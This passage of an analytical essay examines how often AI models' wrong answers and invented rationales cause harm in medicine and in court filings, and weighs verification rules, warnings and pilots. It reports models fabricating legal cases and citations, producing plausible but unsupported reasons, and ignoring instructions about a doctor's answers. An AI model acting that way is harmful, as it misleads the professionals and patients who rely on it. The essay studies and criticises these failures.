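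Medical advice is a small part of these cases, which are mostly about children, suicide and violence. The states are relying on consumer protection laws, as Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) explains, so much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI misled the public. A state can often win such a case without proving that any particular person relied on a false statement and was injured. Even a win for the states might therefore provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT's medical advice does harm.

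### Clinicians relying on a tool

None of these patients had a professional reviewing the advice, so their cases do not test the checking argument. A test would need a case in which a clinician accepted a model's wrong or unsupported output and a patient was worse off as a result. The closest report in the safety literature is *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical devices and patient safety. ECRI ranks chatbots first among its ten hazards for 2026 and says they have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

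ECRI's most specific example concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The current leaves the body through a pad on the skin called a return electrode, which needs good contact over a large area. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and it answered that this was appropriate. Following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI was testing the chatbot, so nobody followed the advice or was burned.

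ECRI ranks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. It tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health such as OpenEvidence, which draws on medical journals and is open only to physicians. ECRI's separate list of patient safety concerns for 2026 puts the use of AI in diagnosis first. ECRI draws on incident investigations and reporting databases as well as its own tests, so real injuries may have contributed to its concern, but its announcement of the chatbot hazard does not describe any.

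The table grades the medical evidence by how many of the three elements somebody has shown.

| Item | Wrong or unsupported output | Reliance | Loss | Number shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Likely, from the doctors' own test | Patient's account | Hospital record | Two, and part of the third |
| Winters | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | None yet |
| Nelson | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | None yet |
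| Suits by eight states | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | None yet |
| ECRI's electrode question | Shown | Nobody relied on it | None | One |

### Why clinical harm is hard to see

Few cases of harm have been published, given how many people use language models. Harm may be rare, or it may be common and seldom recognised. The published cases are not enough to tell which, because nobody knows how many consultations they come from or what share of the injuries they represent.

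The known cases of harm are compatible with very different rates of harm. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites. If one in a million of them came to serious harm, that would be 40 people a day, or nearly 15,000 a year, and a handful of case reports and lawsuits would capture almost none of them. If the true number were 100 a year, that would be fewer than one in 100 million consultations, which most people would consider very safe. The known cases also leave out anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time, since patients who recover have no reason to sue and rarely appear in case reports.

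A second difficulty is that medical records seldom mention AI. A doctor who consults a chatbot between appointments will record her decision, and perhaps her reasons, but probably not where the reasons came from. Patients may not mention using AI either. The man with bromide poisoning at first denied taking any medicines or supplements. His doctors worked out the likely diagnosis from his blood tests and a call to poison control, and he told them about ChatGPT only after he had begun to improve. If he had not told them, the case would have been recorded as an unexplained bromide poisoning.

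Reporting systems do not fill this gap. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must notify the Food and Drug Administration when one of their devices may have caused a serious injury. General chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, as ECRI notes, so their developers have no such duty. The problem extends to equipment that hospitals buy. ECRI's *AI Resources* offers a guide to reporting AI problems, with advice on how to tell whether a device uses AI, which suggests that staff do not always know.

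Even when everyone agrees that a patient was harmed, the error is usually recorded as the clinician's, because she made the decision and signed the note. If she missed a blood clot because a model had produced a convincing rationale for a torn muscle, a reviewer will see a doctor who settled on a diagnosis too early, as doctors often did before language models existed. ECRI's patient safety list also includes the failure to recognise and report harm, and a culture of blame. According to TechTarget, ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated systems and to staff who don't feel safe speaking up. A doctor who had followed a chatbot would have an extra reason not to report the harm, because she would be admitting that she had not checked its answer.

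Harm is even less likely to be recorded when the advice is sound but the reasons given for it are bad. If a doctor learns a false rule from a rationale and later misses a diagnosis because of it, nobody is likely to connect the mistake to the rationale.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have a much fuller record of harm than medicine does. A brief is a permanent document that lists its sources, and an opposing lawyer, who has no equivalent in medicine, is paid to look for faults in it. A judge who finds an invented case will usually describe it in a published decision. These reasons have little to do with how well lawyers check their work.

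The record is usually taken to start with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* gives the details. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help them oppose a motion to dismiss the claim. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

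In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the problem was discovered. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

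The output and the reliance on it are about as well documented as they could be, and the lawyers plainly suffered a loss. The client's loss is less clear, because Castel dismissed the claim on the same day for being filed too late. One of the invented decisions would have helped to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. If no real decision supported that argument, the client would have lost anyway. The invented case appeared where his argument most needed an authority and had none, as one would expect from a program that produces text to fit the claim it is given.

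Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves. Courts issued 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

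He may be right, but part of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding cases. His database held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. Based on the later figures, and assuming an even spread over the second quarter, courts had issued roughly 1,630 by then, so the database was missing about 175. If most of the missing decisions were recent, a similar gap today could account for much of the fall between the first and third quarters. The fourth-quarter count is too incomplete to mean much.

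The total could overstate or understate the problem. Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so he omits fakes that nobody noticed and disputes that settled first. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair given that US state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, and that 96% of the summer associates in a survey Hicks cites had used AI at work.

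A Nebraska case shows how uncertain the role of AI can be. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked properly, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a commercial tracker of AI incidents listed the case with "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved, although its entry mentioned the lawyer's denial. Her denial does not prove that AI was absent. People miscited cases before 2022, though they seldom made them up entirely.

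Real cases cited for points they do not support are harder to spot than invented cases, so a fall in invented cases would not mean that legal rationales had become sound. Hicks describes errors ranging from fake cases to arguments that "quietly hurt the client". Such arguments are unlikely to end up in Charlotin's database.

### What the invented citations cost

Recent sanctions have often been harsher than in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge ordered a California lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after finding inaccurate and fictitious citations in three of his filings. The judge also barred him from the case, a Massachusetts insurance dispute, so his clients lost the lawyer they had chosen. In *State v. Smith*, the court referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It also struck out the fictitious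 citations and the arguments attached to them, so her client lost those arguments whether or not they had merit.

Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote in January 2026 that citing invented cases wastes the time and money of the court and the opposing party, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). She added that it may damage the reputation of judges named as authors of the fake opinions. These losses occur even if the court spots every fake and decides the case correctly.

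The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. It shared the results with the Guardian, and Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises them. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The people involved were trained to check such rulings and, with that much money at stake, had good reason to.

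Some of these errors came from tools that their users may not have thought of as legal research tools. A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search, so she might never have decided to ask a chatbot for a case.

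In another case on the Bureau's list, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it to write a victim personal statement, in which victims tell a court how a crime has affected them. The officer told it to aim for the highest sentence and to make a judge weep, so the statement was a post hoc rationalisation by design. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but rejected the offender's attempt to challenge his four-year sentence.

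### Authors who say the conclusion stands

Some legal arguments succeed even when the lawyer has cited invented cases. Charlotin told AFP that such citations ruin a lawyer's credibility, but that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". In one case, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Such cases are the clearest public examples of a sound recommendation with an unsupported rationale. Writers outside the courtroom have also argued that their conclusions still held after readers discovered that some of their sources did not exist.

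Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, wrote a sworn expert declaration for the state of Minnesota in 2024 about the dangers of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). The state was defending a law that restricted the use of deepfakes to influence elections, which two people had challenged in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had apparently treated his notes to himself to add a citation as requests to write one. He stood by the declaration's substance and offered real articles that supported the same points.

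Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the expert's declaration in January 2025 and refused to accept a corrected one. In her view, the invented citations had shattered his credibility with the court, despite his expertise. She also declined to block the law, for reasons unrelated to deepfake research, so the state prevailed at that stage without his testimony.

Deloitte, the consulting firm, made a similar defence of a report for the Australian government. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version,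 which disclosed the use of GPT-4o and stated that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

Some corrections replaced one invented reference with several real ones. Rudge inferred from this that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

The first "Make America Healthy Again" report, which the White House issued in May 2025, cited several studies that did not exist. Chandra and Shors (2025) recount in *When sycophancy and bias meet medicine* that officials first pushed back against the journalists who discovered this, then admitted to "minor citation errors". The health department maintained that the substance of the report was unchanged. Chandra and Shors find it ironic that one of the report's main recommendations concerned research that other scientists cannot reproduce. They note that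 language models often invent citations, which makes AI a likely but unproven source.

All three documents certainly contain unsupported output. Reliance is harder to establish, and nobody has identified a voter, a benefit claimant or a child who was worse off because of an invented reference. The defence that no harm was done is therefore hard to refute under the three-part standard, but this does not settle whether the documents' conclusions are still valid.

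### When a conclusion survives the loss of its sources

The logic is right, since deepfakes may well be dangerous even if two articles about them do not exist. The claim is then only as strong as its other support, so the defence works if somebody can state that support and it is good enough without the missing sources.

An invented citation can also weaken a conclusion by making the reader doubt the author's other citations. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and a report cites three independent studies that each triple the odds in its favour. The odds rise to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If one study turns out to be invented, the other two still give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But the reader has also learned that the author did not check that study, and may now doubt the description of the other two. If each of them is now worth only a factor of 1.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or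 69%. The reader can get back to 90% by opening both studies and finding that they are sound, but the author should already have checked them.

A real source that replaces an invented one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author chose it to support a claim already made. If researchers have run 20 studies of an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one supports the claim is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). An author who looks for a supportive study will therefore probably find one even if the claim is false, and finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most about 1.6. A supportive result from a single study chosen before anyone knew the outcome, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, would multiply those odds by 16 (0.80/0.05). Hancock knows his field and may have remembered the real articles all along, which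 would make this objection weaker for him than for an author who looks for studies only after a journalist has called.

Some legal claims depend on the decisions cited for them. The statement "courts have held that bankruptcy pauses this deadline" is false if those decisions do not exist and no others say the same. The same applies to Deloitte's quotation from the Federal Court. A report could still be right that a penalty system is unlawful, but it would need to base that conclusion on what judges actually wrote. By contrast, a claim that almost every specialist accepts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, is still well supported if its footnote is wrong.

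Authors who use this defence also have to say whether the sources influenced their conclusion. If the sources did, losing them should have weakened the conclusion at least a little; otherwise, the text gave readers a false impression of what the conclusion was based on. This is the ablation test applied to a person. Rudge's observation about the replacement references suggests that some of Deloitte's claims would have failed it. Plenty of honest human writing would fail it too, since scholars often write a sentence from general knowledge and add a reference afterwards. That habit is fairly harmless when the reference is real and the author has read it, because the reader can still use it to check the claim.

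A reader given an invented reference loses the details that a real study would have supplied. A real paper on deepfakes would report who took part, how large the effect was and when it failed to appear. Someone deciding how strict an election law should be needs those details more than the claim that deepfakes mislead people. Officials deciding whether to suspend automatic benefit penalties need to know what the court held and which kind of decision its ruling covered. They learn from "the conclusion stands" only that the recommendation is unchanged, not when it would stop being right.

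It also matters who says the work is sound. The judge who fined a lawyer and then granted part of his motion had considered the law himself, so his decision was evidence that part of the argument was sound. Deloitte and the White House were vouching for their own work, after failing to catch the invented sources in their own checks.

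## Ways to reduce misplaced reliance, and rules that assume expert review

The checking argument has four premises, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the others. For example, showing the source of a dose lets a doctor confirm the dose, but it does not make her open the source or think about what the answer left out.

### Making the support real

Retrieval is the usual way to make a model's facts and sources more reliable. The software searches a collection of documents, gives the best passages to the model, and shows them beside the answer. CORA, the dermatology system tested by Chanda and colleagues, searches in up to three rounds. One model plans the searches and checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If they are not, it lists what is missing and searches again. Another model then answers from the ten best passages, and the physician sees the passages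 it cites, with the relevant sentences highlighted.

Retrieval hardly helped GPT-5, a strong model, on exam questions, raising its score from 92.7% to 93.0%. It helped more on questions from case reports published after the models' training, where GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5% and the much weaker Gemma 3 rose from 37.5% to 60.2%. But these figures cover only the questions for which CORA classified the retrieved passages as sufficient, which were 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of those from case reports. On the rest, it would have to decline or answer from passages it had classified as insufficient.

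Physicians also judged that only 60.6% of the passages supported the answer. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that makes the answer correct, and Chanda and colleagues think such passages may be more dangerous than no citation. They suggest testing software that warns when a search was weak, distinguishes passages that prove the answer from those that merely share its subject, and requires physicians to complete a check before changing their own answer. Reading all of this takes time, and the researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages because physicians would have needed too long to read them.

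A second system can also check each claim in an answer before anyone reads it. SourceCheckup already checks whether each statement's sources support it, and a hospital could use a similar program to flag the statements that fail. Suppose an answer contains nine supported statements and one unsupported one. If the checker catches 80% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, it will average 0.8 correct flags and 0.9 false ones per answer. A doctor who finds most flags false may soon stop checking them. The checker would also miss omissions. Every claim in Llama's rationale for giving epinephrine to the man with swollen lips was true or defensible, so all of them might have passed.

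Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried to score how well a whole case supports a diagnosis. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a diagnosis of N tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | case, earlier tokens))

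If a diagnosis has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, its perplexity is 5.

The researchers cut off 392 published case reports before the diagnosis. They then used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score lists of ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023. The median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect diagnosis were picked at random, the correct one had the lower perplexity 67% of the time.

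Perplexity is too weak a signal to rank a list of diagnoses. The correct diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only 82 of the 340 GPT-4 lists that contained it (24%). GPT-4 had already put it first in 214 of them (63%), so re-sorting the lists by perplexity would have made them much worse. Much of the signal may also come from wording. A statistical model that used only features such as the length of the diagnosis and how common its words were did nearly as well as perplexity (64% against 67%). Scoring each diagnosis against the wrong patient's case would show how much the case contributes, but the researchers did not try this.

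Hirosawa and colleagues do not recommend ranking diagnoses by this perplexity score alone, but they think it could supplement other ways of ranking, auditing and studying them. A low perplexity means that the diagnosis is text that tends to follow such a case, which is closer to plausibility than to support. Because models produce unsupported reasons by writing likely text, testing whether text is likely seems a poor way to catch them, even as a supplement.

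### Helping the reader find bad reasons

A rationale usually lists the evidence for an answer, but a user can also ask for the evidence against it. For the man with swollen lips, a good reply would have mentioned that he had no rash or wheezing and that his lips had swollen before. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built this into a customised version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the AI each analysed a case, the software showed a table of the possible diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and the evidence for and against it.

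The trial did not test this table separately from the rest of the system. In 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first, the model left the table out despite its instructions. The evidence in such a table can also be false. The AI wrote that one patient had a fever, when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F and the usual threshold is 100.4°F. A doctor noticed the error, and the model's reply acknowledged it. The checking argument held here, for a fact that the doctor could compare with the case in front of her.

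A model's answer can also include the finding that would change its recommendation. For the man with the swollen calf, it might say that a normal ultrasound of the veins would make a clot much less likely. A doctor can then look for that finding, and software can test the statement by changing the finding and rerunning the case. This is an ablation test on a single patient, so it needs several runs to separate a real effect from chance variation. The test would also pass a faithful but bad reason, such as the mother's substance use if that had really led the model to diagnose DiGeorge syndrome.

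Stating uncertainty can help if the stated uncertainty tracks accuracy. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". A system can also decline to answer. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% when *c* is 3.

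Physicians found at least one passage supporting CORA's answer for 154 of 192 questions. CORA answered about 143 of these correctly, and 25 of the other 38. These results suggest that declining to answer the 38 would have withheld 13 wrong answers and 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good. CORA would still have given about 11 wrong answers that appeared to have support, the kind physicians found hardest to reject.

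Doctors seem to rely less on a model's output when they notice that its reasoning is bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as circular or hallucinated in 50 cases. They ranked its final output second or third for reliance in 49 of those cases, compared with about 33 expected from random ranking. Some of those outputs may have been correct, since the physicians sometimes distrusted correct outputs.

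### Committing to a view first

Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's advice is meant to stop them from anchoring on it. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Forty-three answered first using ordinary resources such as Google, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own.

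| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI after the doctor's answer | 82% |
| AI before the doctor's answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3.0-point difference between doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis and those who saw it first could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first therefore did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

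The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who then consulted the AI, not from a separate group, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. Everett and colleagues compare their results with Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same vignettes and found that ordinary GPT-4 barely helped doctors. They attribute the difference to their system's design, which is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case.

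The trial did not include planted errors in the AI's advice, so it cannot show whether answering before consulting the AI protects doctors from wrong advice. After consulting the AI, doctors who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, did equally well in 83, and did worse in 12. Of these doctors, 97% agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence. Some of that confidence was justified, because many of their first answers were right and the AI's answers often matched theirs.

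That agreement meant less than it seemed, because the doctors had to paste their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not fully prevent them from influencing its list. A simple remedy would be for the software to record the doctor's answer but keep it from the model until the model has finished its own analysis.

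### Warnings that vary with the case

A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, to two groups. Each physician evaluated six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

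One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to anchor their expectations, and a confidence rating with a coloured light for each case. The rating was the average of confidence scores for the recommendation from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, scores of 95%, 95% and 75% would average 88% and turn the light red.

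Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused among physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, a worthwhile gain from warnings that take seconds to read. The physicians saw the anchor and the lights together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

The main result also averages all six cases, so it does not show whether the warnings led physicians to use less of the correct advice. If the warnings did not change scores on the three cases with correct advice, they raised scores on the three with flawed advice by an average of 15.2 points. If they lowered scores on the cases with correct advice by 5 points, the average gain on the others was 20.2 points.

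This would matter in practice, because models are seldom wrong half the time. If the advice were wrong in one case in ten, the warnings would raise scores by about 1.5 points with no loss on correct advice. With a 5-point loss on correct advice, they would lower scores by 2.5 points at the same error rate, and would help only if the advice were wrong in more than about 20% of cases (5/25.2). A hospital considering the lights would need to know how much they lower scores when the advice is correct.

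The lights may also have worked better in the trial than they would in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating flawed recommendations that were not its own. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes, which it might well rate too highly.

### When two models agree

Having other models rate an answer is most useful when they disagree, because the doctor then knows to look again. Their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because models learn from much of the same text and so tend to make the same mistakes.

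Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, they will agree on a wrong answer only 1% of the time. When they agree, they will be right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability of a right answer from 80% to only 86%.

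The models may also have received the same false statement from a patient's record, or the second may have received the first one's answer. Comparing their reasons would help if independent arguments led to the same diagnosis, but Bolla and colleagues' measure of overlap was too crude to show whether models reason differently.

A second model is more useful when it avoids a weakness of the first, as the separate reasoning model did in the tests by Zuo and colleagues. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the output gave only limited protection against a patient's mistaken belief.

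### The American test for decision-support software

American law comes close to including the argument that experts can check software's advice in its definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software that meets four criteria is not a device and is therefore exempt from the rules for devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency applies these criteria.

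1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

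To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also include relevant patient details and identify missing data. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it identifies the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient meets their criteria. A program that ranks depression treatments from a database of studies does not qualify if it leaves out the full study reports and does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

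Lawyers have noted that this leaves much open. *A Relaxing 2026*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, describes the transparency requirement as softer than before, because a summary is enough if the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the FDA briefly mentions AI as one method a developer might describe.

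The fourth criterion suits software that applies a published guideline by fixed rules, because the guideline on the screen produced the recommendation. A language model can display the same guideline beside a recommendation it reached in some other way, so the doctor may be reviewing an argument for the recommendation rather than its basis. Many language models would fail a strict reading of the criterion, because their developers cannot show that the stated reasons produced the recommendation. On a loose reading, a persuasive but unsupported rationale with a few citations might be enough.

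The criterion also depends on what the developer intends and displays, not on whether professionals catch mistakes. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. A more informative test would be to plant unsupported reasons in the output and count how many the intended users notice.

The FDA takes automation bias into account. In its view, software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. But doctors are often short of time even when a decision is not urgent. In the Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues, the specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each of the chatbot's reports.

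The rule still has some value when a rationale is bad. A doctor who can see the full studies and the patient's details can find her own reasons for a decision, and a note that a test result is missing may alert her to something the rationale left out. But this material helps only if she uses it, and the developer can meet the criterion even if she doesn't.

### Duties to oversee and verify

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

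Awareness alone is weak protection, since the physicians in the first Qazi trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still missed many errors. Article 14 requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not require this for medical advice, where a second reviewer would be expensive.

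The article also applies only to high-risk systems. These include much of the software that needs outside assessment as a medical device, and systems that help judges research the law. They generally do not include a private lawyer's research tool or a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults.

Professional duties cover such uses because they apply to the person, not the product. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This duty is fairly clear because anyone can look up a case and read it. Courts have fined lawyers who did not, but invented cases have still reached the courts.

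In medicine, it is harder to say what counts as verification. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a rationale for it. A doctor who cannot may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

This requirement is a sensible response to doctors who copy an answer without thinking, but a doctor could satisfy it by copying the rationale too. Her note would contain a reasonable argument in professional language, and a board reading it later could not easily tell whether she had checked the argument or pasted it. A better record would show what she looked up, what she concluded before seeing the AI's answer, and what changed her mind.

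### Checking decisions instead of reasons

A regulator can also measure how often a system's decisions are right, without relying on the reasons it gives. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots in the state, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

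Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments, and that physician review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

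If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a system with a 3% rate would get through 100 patients without a serious error only about 5% of the time. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. The weekly sample is less sensitive. If it covered 20 patients, it would miss, in about four weeks out of five, a new problem affecting 1% of prescriptions.

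Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, set higher numbers for physician review. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched those of physicians over the first five months. This is only modest evidence because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

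Counting correct decisions has a clear advantage over reviewing reasons, because an eloquent rationale cannot improve the score if the reviewer never reads it. But the reviewer can still anchor on the AI's choice. It would be better if she chose a treatment from the patient's information alone and someone else compared her prescription with the AI's. Following up patients to see whether their acne cleared and whether their skin reacted badly would give even stronger evidence.

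This method suits acne because the task is narrow and most mistakes will be minor and reversible. The count should restart if the company replaces the model. Rare, serious errors are much harder to rule out. To be similarly confident that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 does serious harm, physicians would have to review about 30,000 and find no serious harm in any of them.
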